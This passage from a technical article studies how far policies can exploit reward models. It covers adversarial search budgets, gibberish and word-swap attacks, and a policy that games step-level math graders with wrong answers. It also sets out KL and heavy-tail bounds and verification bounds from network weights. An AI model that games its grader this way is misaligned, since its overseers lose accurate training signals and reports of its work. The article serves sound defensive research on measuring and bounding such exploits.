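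### A sixteenfold larger search

Tamber and colleagues also measured how much an attack's success depends on effort. Each attack starts with a text that should lose a comparison and edits it until it wins. At each step, a program makes several variants of each text in its pool, scores them all and keeps the best for the next step. The effort is roughly the number of texts kept, times the number of variants of each, times the number of steps.

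The experiment compared a small search with a large one on two retrievers, which are models that score documents for relevance to a search query. One retriever had no special protection, and the other had been trained to resist the random insertions, deletions and swaps of characters and words that the attack uses. The attack succeeded if an irrelevant passage became the top result.

| | Small search: up to 8,192 variants | Large search: up to 131,072 variants |
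|---|---|---|
| Unprotected retriever | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Retriever trained against the attack | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The training made exploits harder to find but did not remove most of them. It seems to have removed most of the weakness when tested with the small search, but with 16 times the search effort, the attack succeeds against the protected retriever more often than the small search did against the unprotected one.

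These figures are for retrievers, and Tamber and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for reward models. There is reason to expect a similar pattern, since both kinds of model turn a text into a score and the attack treats them identically, but it would be risky to assume the effect is the same size.

An estimate of the ceiling should therefore include how much search effort produced it, preferably as a series of results at increasing budgets. If the best score is still rising when the budget runs out, the search has not converged. A flat curve is better evidence of convergence, but still weak, since the search may be stuck. Zhang and colleagues gained ten points by changing both the attacker and the substitution, and running the first attack for more steps might never have achieved that gain.

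### Whether gibberish matters in practice

TOMPA's scores could greatly overestimate the reward a policy could obtain in ordinary RLHF. Gibberish is extremely unlikely under the reference policy, so the KL penalty for producing it would be very large. Zhang and colleagues' attack had no such penalty and relied on a substitution that no real training run contains. Their bound applies to policies that may write anything, and the maximum for policies that must stay close to natural text could be much lower.

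The objection is right about the size of the number, but the exploits are still relevant if readable text can also exploit reward models, and there is evidence that it can. The prompt-repeating and unpunctuated replies that Bukharin and colleagues found are readable. Tamber and colleagues' word-swapping attack also tends to produce far more readable text than their other attacks. In 93.7% of attempts, it raised a rejected reply's score above the preferred reply's on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model with a Llama-3.1 base, the same specification as Zhang and colleagues' main target.

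Word swaps can change a reply's meaning, so not all of those successes are exploits. In one published example, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected reply gives instructions for generating racial slurs. When the edited reply outscores the refusal, most of the harmful instructions remain, but its closing lines have become a garbled statement that such content is illegal, so part of the increase in score may be deserved. The study reports how often edited replies win but not by how much, so it gives no margin for readable replies to compare with the 26-point margin.

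Stronger evidence comes from reward models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to maximise the scores they give on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The model wrote natural text and earned an average reward above 0.9, but fewer than 4% of its answers were correct.

These graders' scores have a maximum of 1, so the result locates the ceiling for the problems quite precisely. Suppose the average reward is 0.9 and the 4% of correct answers all score 1. The wrong answers must then average at least

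$$\frac{0.9 - 0.04}{0.96} \approx 0.896$$

If failing means getting the final answer wrong, the maximum reward for failing is between about 0.90 and 1. A correct solution can also score close to 1, so the exploit earns at most slightly more. It mainly helps a policy that can't solve the problems, such as this 1.5-billion-parameter one.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style. The exploits differed between the two families of grader they tested. The Skywork grader, which estimates the chance of success from the reasoning so far, rewarded elaborate but flawed arguments. The Qwen grader checks for the first mistake, and a solution gets the score of its worst step. With this grader, the policy learned to write very little, which left few steps that could contain a mistake.

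Before training any policy, Tiwari and colleagues had used gradients to search for a string of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, but this search missed the Qwen grader's weakness. With 100 tokens, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 for the smaller Skywork grader but fell from 0.66 to 0.44 for the Qwen grader. The search could only insert tokens into solutions that already contained mistakes, whereas the trained policy could write a new solution and leave almost everything out.

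## The ceiling for policies that stay close to the starting model

RLHF's KL penalty discourages a policy from moving far from the reference policy. A designer may therefore care more about a restricted ceiling, the highest average score a policy can get while always failing the intended task and staying close to the reference policy.

For a given prompt $x$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

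where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and the logarithm is natural, which makes the unit a nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Now take a set of responses that the reference policy produces with total probability $q$. A policy that gives only those responses, in their original proportions, has a divergence of $\log(1/q)$. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can therefore always answer from a set that the reference policy hits only once in 22,000 responses.

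If $R$ is the proxy reward and $F$ the failing set, the restricted ceiling for a budget of $\delta$ nats is

$$\text{ceiling}(\delta) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(F)=1,\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\delta$$

### An exact formula for the limit

The problem is easier without the requirement to fail. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a known result about RLHF's penalised objective. If the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales:

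$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big]$$

This is called the tilted policy. KL divergence is never negative, so for any policy $\pi$,

$$0 \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]}{\beta} + \log Z_\beta$$

Rearranging gives an upper limit on the average score of every policy within the budget. The limit holds for every positive $\beta$, and the lowest one is exact:

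$$\max_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)\le\delta} \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \;=\; \inf_{\beta>0}\Big\{\beta\delta + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big]\Big\}$$

The tilted policy with divergence exactly $\delta$ reaches this value. If the budget is large enough for a policy to always give the top-scoring response, the formula returns the top score.

Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expression in braces becomes $\beta\delta + \mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2\delta}$. The highest average score within the budget is then

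$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$$

so a policy needs four times the budget to double its gain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that a square-root limit of this kind holds whenever the reference policy's scores are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails fall at least as fast as a bell curve's. Scores between 0 and 1 always qualify, with $\sigma$ at most 0.5, so for such a grader the gain can never exceed $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. This is a certified upper bound that requires no search. It limits the gain to 0.22 at a budget of 0.1 nats, but at 2 nats it allows a gain of 1, which says nothing.

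### Always failing uses part of the budget

A policy that always fails has already moved away from a reference policy that sometimes succeeds. If the reference policy fails with probability $p$, then for any policy whose outputs all lie in the failing set,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid F)\big)$$

where $\pi_0(\cdot\mid F)$ is the distribution of the reference policy's failing responses. The policy spends $\log(1/p)$ nats on always failing and can use only the rest to choose failures that score well. With bell-curve scores among the failing responses,

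$$\text{ceiling}(\delta) = \mu_F + \sigma_F\sqrt{2\big(\delta - \log(1/p)\big)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference policy fails 10% of the time and that its failing responses have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. With a budget of 10 nats, always failing uses 2.30 nats and leaves 7.70, so the ceiling is $2\sqrt{15.4}$, or about 7.85. If the policy did not have to fail, the ceiling for the same mean and standard deviation would be 8.94.

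| Reference policy's failure rate | Cost of always failing (nats) | Ceiling at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 8.63 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 7.85 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 6.57 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 4.97 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 2.51 |

If the reference policy fails less than once in 22,000 responses, no policy within 10 nats of it can fail every time. A better starting model therefore lowers the restricted ceiling even if the grader stays the same. But the effect is gradual. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% lowers the ceiling by only 1.28.

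The exploit margin also depends on the budget. Suppose the other 90% of responses are honest work with a higher mean score, 1, but a smaller standard deviation, 1.5. At 5 nats, the best honest policy averages 5.69 and the best failing policy 4.65, so exploiting the grader earns less reward than honest work. At 10 nats, the averages are 7.67 and 7.85, so exploiting earns slightly more. As the budget grows, the spread of scores matters more than the mean, so a grader that scores failures erratically can become exploitable even if it gives them low scores on average.

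Training normally limits the average divergence over many prompts rather than on each one. A policy can then use more of the allowed divergence on prompts where exploits require little of it, which makes the ceiling at least as high as it would be with the same limit on every prompt.

### Estimating the limit from samples

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to raise the score while staying close to the reference policy. It draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the reference policy satisfies

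$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

a bound that Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues. For $n = 1{,}000$ it is 5.9 nats. The real divergence can be lower if several draws tie or the list of outputs is short. In Wahi's five-output example, even endless draws under proxy A can only ever settle on output e, which costs 5.3 nats.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 responses averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives a policy with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the starting model, and the highest average any policy can reach at that divergence is 3.44 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal for its divergence, but each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws. Reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion draws.

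The same draws give a lower bound on the restricted ceiling. A researcher ranks 1,000 responses by score and reads down from the top until one fails the task. In the illustration with a 10% failure rate, the pool contains about 100 failing responses, and the best of them scores 5.0 on average. The exact limit at the same divergence is 5.4. The researcher has to read many responses only if failures are rare near the top of the ranking, and in that case responses that perform the task are already outscoring the exploits.

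Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the curve of reward against divergence without training a policy. They weight each sampled response by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its reward, and compare the weighted average reward with the unweighted average. The same weights give an estimate of the divergence, and repeating this for many values of $\beta$ traces the curve. To estimate the ceiling for failing policies, a researcher would keep only the failing responses and add $\log(1/p)$ to each divergence, where $p$ is the probability that the starting model's response fails.

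The estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, but any finite sample limits it. The estimated reward is a weighted average of the sampled scores, so it can't exceed the highest one, and the estimated divergence can't exceed $\log n$ for $n$ responses. With 1,000 responses, the curve stops at 6.9 nats, and it becomes unreliable well before that because a few responses carry nearly all the weight.

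On two tasks, safe responses and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, scored well below it at the same KL divergence. They present their exact result as disproving the earlier claim that reward grows with the square root of KL divergence, but for bell-curve scores their expression reduces to $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$, so the square root is a special case of their result.

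Reinforcement learning is not safe just because it scores below the limit at a given divergence, since it also moves much further from the reference policy than best-of-n does, as Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*. Researchers routinely record the divergence during training, so a designer can take $\delta$ from an earlier run instead of guessing it.

### Heavy tails remove the limit

The formula depends on the average of $e^{R/\beta}$, which rare but very high scores can dominate. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a score falls more slowly than any exponential as the score rises. For such a distribution, this average is infinite for every $\beta$, so the formula returns infinity for any positive budget.

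Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this by constructing the policies. They choose a high threshold $t$, raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, and leave everything else in its original proportions. The average score rises by at least about $c$. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(R>t)}$$

and for a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

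For example, suppose the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses gains 15 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. If it instead scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed, the KL divergence needed for the same gain would grow with $t$, because the probability of scoring above $t$ falls faster than exponentially.

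Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as utility, which is the true reward, plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference policy, while its average utility stays close to the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy in the example does not meet the ceiling's definition of a failing policy, because 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are ordinary. A policy that always fails must still have a divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$, but if the failing responses have heavy-tailed scores, its ceiling is infinite at any divergence limit above that value.

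If the proxy reward is light-tailed, a policy that can diverge only a limited amount from the starting model can gain only a limited amount of reward, and that gain goes to zero as the allowed divergence does. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises utility without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and they say it seems not to hold in practice. In one of their counterexamples, utility follows a standard bell curve, but only responses with utility between −1 and 1 have any error. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling responses, and no amount of selection raises average utility above 1. Light tails therefore keep the score finite but don't guarantee that high-scoring responses are good.

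### What the measured tails show

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with bell curves and exponential distributions, and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to measure how slowly a tail falls.

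The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The chatbot's texts are more relevant, because a real reference policy writes text rather than random tokens. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward models appear light-tailed, and that their errors probably are too.

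A sample of 16,000 texts gives information about events only as rare as about 1 in 16,000, or 9.7 nats. To find rarer high-scoring replies, Kwa and colleagues used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of the token-swapping search that Christian and colleagues ran on a different reward model. The best reply scored 2.24, while the chatbot's average was about −0.33. But the chatbot's log-probability of producing that reply is about −1,340. A policy that gave it 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points and diverge from the chatbot by 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could always answer from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the chatbot's responses, which would gain far more.

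The search covered a tiny part of possible replies, and Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart in some situations.

### A tail on a bounded score

A language model with a maximum reply length can produce only finitely many replies, so the reward scores for those replies have a maximum and their distribution cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat the distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if the scores reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their actual range.

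Within a small KL budget, the reward available from an exploit depends on how much it gains per nat of KL divergence. Suppose a reply has reference probability $q$ and scores $G$ above the reference policy's average. A policy that gives this reply a small fraction $\alpha$ of the time, with $\alpha$ much larger than $q$, gains $\alpha G$ and diverges from the reference policy by about $\alpha\log(\alpha/q)$ nats. An exploit is therefore dangerous within a small budget only if $G$ is large relative to $\log(1/q)$. The reply found by Accelerated Coordinate Gradient gains about 0.002 points per nat.

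This also gives a rough estimate of how unlikely TOMPA's gibberish is under the reference policy. The reply found by Accelerated Coordinate Gradient has a negative log-probability of about 10 nats per token. At that rate, a 2,048-token reply would total around 20,000 nats, and a policy limited to 10 nats of divergence from the reference policy could give it only once in about 2,000 responses. Even a 26-point advantage over GPT-5 would then add about 0.01 to the average. But TOMPA's replies repeat the same few terms, which makes them easier to predict, so the real total could be much lower. Scoring the gibberish with the reference policy would settle this with little compute.

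Later work has mostly asked what to do if the tails are heavy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting Rényi divergence, which for an order $a$ greater than 1 is

$$D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{a}\right]$$

Rényi divergence raises the probability ratio to a power, so it increases sharply when a policy makes a very rare response much more likely. In the example with tail probability $1/t^3$, the two policies have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, but their Rényi divergences of order 2 are 11.5 and 18.4. A limit on Rényi divergence therefore keeps the attainable reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed rewards where a limit on KL divergence doesn't.

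The introduction to that paper cites Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in reward-model scores, although Kwa and colleagues measured light ones. The paper's experiments include deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the tokens, so they test the remedy more than they survey reward models. Its analysis of best-of-n is useful for both light and heavy tails. If the probability of exceeding $t$ falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$, the best of $n$ scores grows like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from a thousand draws to a million multiplies this by 1.4 for a bell curve, where $\theta = 2$, but by 4 for a heavy tail with $\theta = 0.5$.

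### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, can estimate scores too rare to appear in a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast the probability that a query elicits some unwanted behaviour from a model. Most queries have a tiny probability of doing so, but among millions a few may have a large one.

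They measured the elicitation probability $p$ of each query in a small sample and converted it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score is close to a straight line at the high end. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, the line gives

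$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

with a negative slope $a$, so $Q(n)$ rises by the same amount each time $n$ grows tenfold.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of up to 90,000 misuse queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. An overestimate is preferable for safety, so the straight-line method is the better choice.

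The same method could estimate how the best failing reward grows with more draws, although Jones and colleagues did not test it on reward-model scores. Suppose the failing responses' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. One in 100 exceeds 4.65 and one in 1,000 exceeds 6.18. Extending the straight line to one in a million gives 10.8, but the true value is 9.5 because a bell curve's tail keeps getting steeper. For a tail heavier than exponential, the estimate would be too low.

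A policy that always answers from the top $1/n$ of the starting model's responses has a KL divergence of $\log n$ nats from that model. Extending a forecast from 1,000 draws to a million therefore raises the allowed divergence from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. The unrestricted ceiling is hundreds or thousands of nats away, so extrapolating the forecast cannot give a reasonable estimate of it.

The forecast can fail even over a short distance. With only ten points, another sample may give a different slope, and the sample may not reach the part of the tail where the line becomes straight. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and they warn that people looking for failures may adapt. Reinforcement learning adapts by design, changing the distribution of responses at every step. A separate kind of exploit that is too rare to appear in the sample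 can't be predicted from the ten highest scores, just as the jump at 2,048 tokens couldn't be predicted from the shorter pieces of TOMPA's replies.

### The scaling curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of reward against KL divergence come from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can optimise a reward model before true quality falls. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

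With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Here $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a gold score of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimising them did less damage.

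The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The curve predicted the gold score well, which is stronger evidence for the curve's form than a fit to data already collected.

But these curves estimate true reward, and the ceiling is a proxy reward. Gao and colleagues also tried to fit the proxy scores, without a satisfactory result. The proxy scores eventually grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as they would for a bell curve. But fits made at low divergence systematically underestimated the scores at high divergence, so a designer who used such a fit to estimate the maximum proxy reward would have guessed too low.

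The curves also average over all outputs, good and bad, and describe what a particular optimiser reached. When the gold score falls, the policy is getting worse, but its outputs may still perform the task. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating the trends, which might not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

Their data also show why light tails offer only limited reassurance. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in proxy score would be a gain in gold score, so the gold score would never fall. It did fall, so the error must depend on the response in a more complicated way. Kwa and colleagues suggest this as a reason why they found light tails while Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation, but they add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

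### Exploits near the starting model

A KL budget helps only if the exploits are far from the reference policy. Wahi's five-output example, in which outputs a, d and e count as failing and b and c as honest, shows how much this distance matters. The table shows the restricted ceiling for each proxy and compares the best failing policy with the best honest policy under the same budget.

| Budget (nats) | Proxy A: failing | Proxy A: honest | Proxy A: margin | Proxy B: failing | Proxy B: honest | Proxy B: margin |
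|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.69 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.74 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

Proxy A gives too much reward to two outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. Exploiting it becomes advantageous only at a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, so a tighter budget removes the incentive. Proxy B gives too much reward to output a, which the reference policy already produces half the time, so always producing it requires only 0.69 nats. The best honest output is rarer, and always producing it requires 1.83 nats. Tightening the budget from 2 nats to 1 therefore restricts honest work more than the exploit, and the exploit's margin over honest work triples.

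Wahi's paper formalizes the general point in a theoretical framework, without experiments on language models. Suppose that the gap between a policy's average proxy and true rewards never exceeds $\varepsilon(d)$ at a distance of $d$ nats from the reference policy, where $\varepsilon$ never decreases as $d$ grows. If the furthest policy in a class is $D$ nats away, the largest gap in the class is at most $\varepsilon(D)$. A class that reaches further can have a higher upper bound without being more exploitable, because its actual largest gap may be below the bound.

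Wahi's counterexample has three outputs, equally likely under the reference policy. All three have a true reward of zero, but the proxy gives the middle one a score of 1. One optimisation method can change the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, which is 0.280 nats from the reference policy and lowers the average proxy reward from 0.33 to 0.15. Another can change them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is only 0.013 nats away but raises the average proxy reward to 0.40. The smaller change does more harm because it shifts probability to the output that the proxy scores wrongly.

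Another version of the bound needs no assumption about how errors grow with distance. If the difference between proxy and true reward always lies in an interval of width $M$, then moving $d$ nats from the reference policy changes the average difference by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. When both rewards are between 0 and 1, $M$ can be as large as 2, in which case the bound allows a change of 1 at half a nat. The bound limits how much the overrating can increase, but not any overrating already present under the reference policy, as there is with proxy B.

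### How low the true reward can fall

The mirror image of the ceiling asks how bad a policy's true reward could be, given its proxy reward and its distance from the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* answers this for a proxy that has a correlation $r$ with the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations. If the proxy gain is $g$, the true gain is at least

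$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared difference from 1 of the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ under the reference policy. It grows exponentially with the Rényi divergence of order 2, so it also makes boosting rare responses very expensive.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter limit by finding the worst true reward that is still consistent with the correlation:

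$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy scores are normally distributed, and the policy is the tilted one. At a divergence of 0.5 nats, the proxy gain is 1 standard deviation, and the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.29 standard deviations. The guarantee falls to zero at about 0.9 nats. At 2 nats, the proxy gain is 2 standard deviations, but the true reward could be 2.6 standard deviations below the reference policy's. Even a correlation of 0.8 therefore guarantees an improvement only for very small changes to the policy. For behavior the reference policy never produces, the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward can be.

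These are worst cases, and training can do much better. In the RLHF experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and a policy trained with no penalty scored 9.16. With the best penalty weights, policies trained with a KL penalty scored 16.81 and those trained with a chi-squared penalty scored 16.94. This is good evidence for staying close to the reference policy. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the experiment is only weak evidence for choosing one penalty over the other.

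## Upper bounds computed from the network itself

Limits based on correlation or KL divergence depend on what the reference policy does, so they give little information about replies it never writes. A reward model's weights determine the score of every possible reply, so a designer who has them can try to prove a maximum score without sampling or searching.

### A bound from the last two layers

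Many open reward models reuse the layers of a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs one number. In models built on Llama, the step before that layer is RMS (root mean square) normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length. If $h$ is the vector of $d$ numbers that enters the normalisation, the last two steps are

$$u = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i\,u_i$$

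Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, $\gamma$ is a learned scale vector and $w$ holds the weights of the scoring layer. However large $h$ is, the squared length of $u$ cannot exceed $d$:

$$\|u\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon} \le d$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a weighted sum never exceeds the length of the weight vector times the length of the vector it multiplies. With $w\odot\gamma$ for the entry-by-entry product of $w$ and $\gamma$, this gives

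$$\text{score} \le \sqrt{d}\,\|w\odot\gamma\|$$

This derivation does not come from a published study, but it uses only the two formulas above, so a designer can check each step by hand.

Suppose $d$ is 4,096 and $\|w\odot\gamma\|$ is 2, an invented figure. Then no reply to any prompt can score above $64 \times 2 = 128$, regardless of its length or tokens. Computing the bound requires only two vectors of 4,096 numbers and takes almost no time.

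The bound may be far too high. A score of 128 requires $u$ to point in exactly the same direction as $w\odot\gamma$, whereas a random direction would typically score within about 2 of zero. The derivation doesn't show that any text can produce the required direction.

Search can raise the lower end of the range. The best gibberish found by TOMPA averaged 44.54 on an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama. If that model ends in these two layers with a width of 4,096, its $\|w\odot\gamma\|$ must be at least 0.70, because a smaller value would make that score impossible. If the value were 2, the maximum reward on those prompts would be between about 45 and 128. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48, so the exploit margin over those answers would be between 27 and 111.

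### Checking a real reward model

The bound applies only if the model ends this way. The page for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a public reward model, on the model-hosting site Hugging Face shows it being loaded as a classifier with one output. *Reward Models*, from the documentation for SGLang, a program that runs such models, lists its class as LlamaForSequenceClassification. A Hugging Face configuration file for another model of this class, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives a width of 4,096 and a value of $\epsilon$ for RMS normalisation.

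The bound should therefore apply to the Skywork model with $\sqrt{d} = 64$. A designer still has to confirm in the code that the normalised vector goes straight into the scoring layer, and compute $\|w\odot\gamma\|$ from the downloaded weights. If the scoring layer adds a constant, the bound shifts by that constant.

URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B started from an earlier version of the same model, but its output layers are different. According to its Hugging Face page, its final layer outputs the parameters of a normal distribution for each of several attributes, with a gating layer on top, and training samples scores from those distributions. Samples from a normal distribution have no upper bound, so the formula above does not cover them. Even if the model uses only the means, a designer would need a separate bound for the gating layer.

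Some models use layer normalisation instead, which also subtracts the mean of $h$ and adds a learned vector $\beta$. The same argument gives the upper bound $\sqrt{d}\,\|w\odot\gamma\| + w\cdot\beta$ for these models.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the code on the Skywork page loads the model in a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, so a careful designer would add an allowance for rounding. According to the page, one implementation of attention may also cause bugs in the 27-billion-parameter version. These could change individual scores but not this bound, because the bound holds whatever the earlier layers compute.

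### Intervals lose track of which values move together

A tighter bound has to use the earlier layers. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. To find the top of the range for a weighted sum, it takes the highest value of every input with a positive weight and the lowest value of every input with a negative weight.

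Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the score

$$\text{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$$

where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is the distance between the inputs, so its true maximum is 1. Interval propagation finds that both differences lie between −1 and 1, so both relu terms lie between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This is a valid upper bound, but it is twice the true maximum because the method forgets that the two terms cannot both be positive.

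Splitting the problem into two cases gives the right answer. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. The score cannot exceed 1 in either case, so 1 is a proved maximum.

The same weakness appears in the reward model's last layers. An entry of $u$ can be as large as 64 only if all the others are zero, but intervals allow every entry to be that large at once. If the 4,096 entries of $w\odot\gamma$ are equal and its norm is 2, intervals give a bound of 8,192 instead of 128.

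The errors also build up with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, where they split a verifier's work between two graphics processors and used intervals for some of the intermediate ranges. For a digit classifier with two layers of 256 units, the resulting bounds almost exactly matched those from a tighter method. The difference reached 5.6 with four layers and 792 with six, though every bound was still valid.

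The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) attributes "stupid mistakes" of this kind to severe overapproximation, but adds that such methods work well in practice.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

CROWN, a widely used method, keeps track of which values move together by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a range. If a relu's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

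$$\text{relu}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

In the two-input example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the first term is at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ and the second is at most $(x_2 - x_1 + 1)/2$. The two bounds sum to exactly 1 because the inputs cancel, and no splitting is needed. *BaB-prob* (2025) explains that a relu needs no approximation if its input never changes sign.

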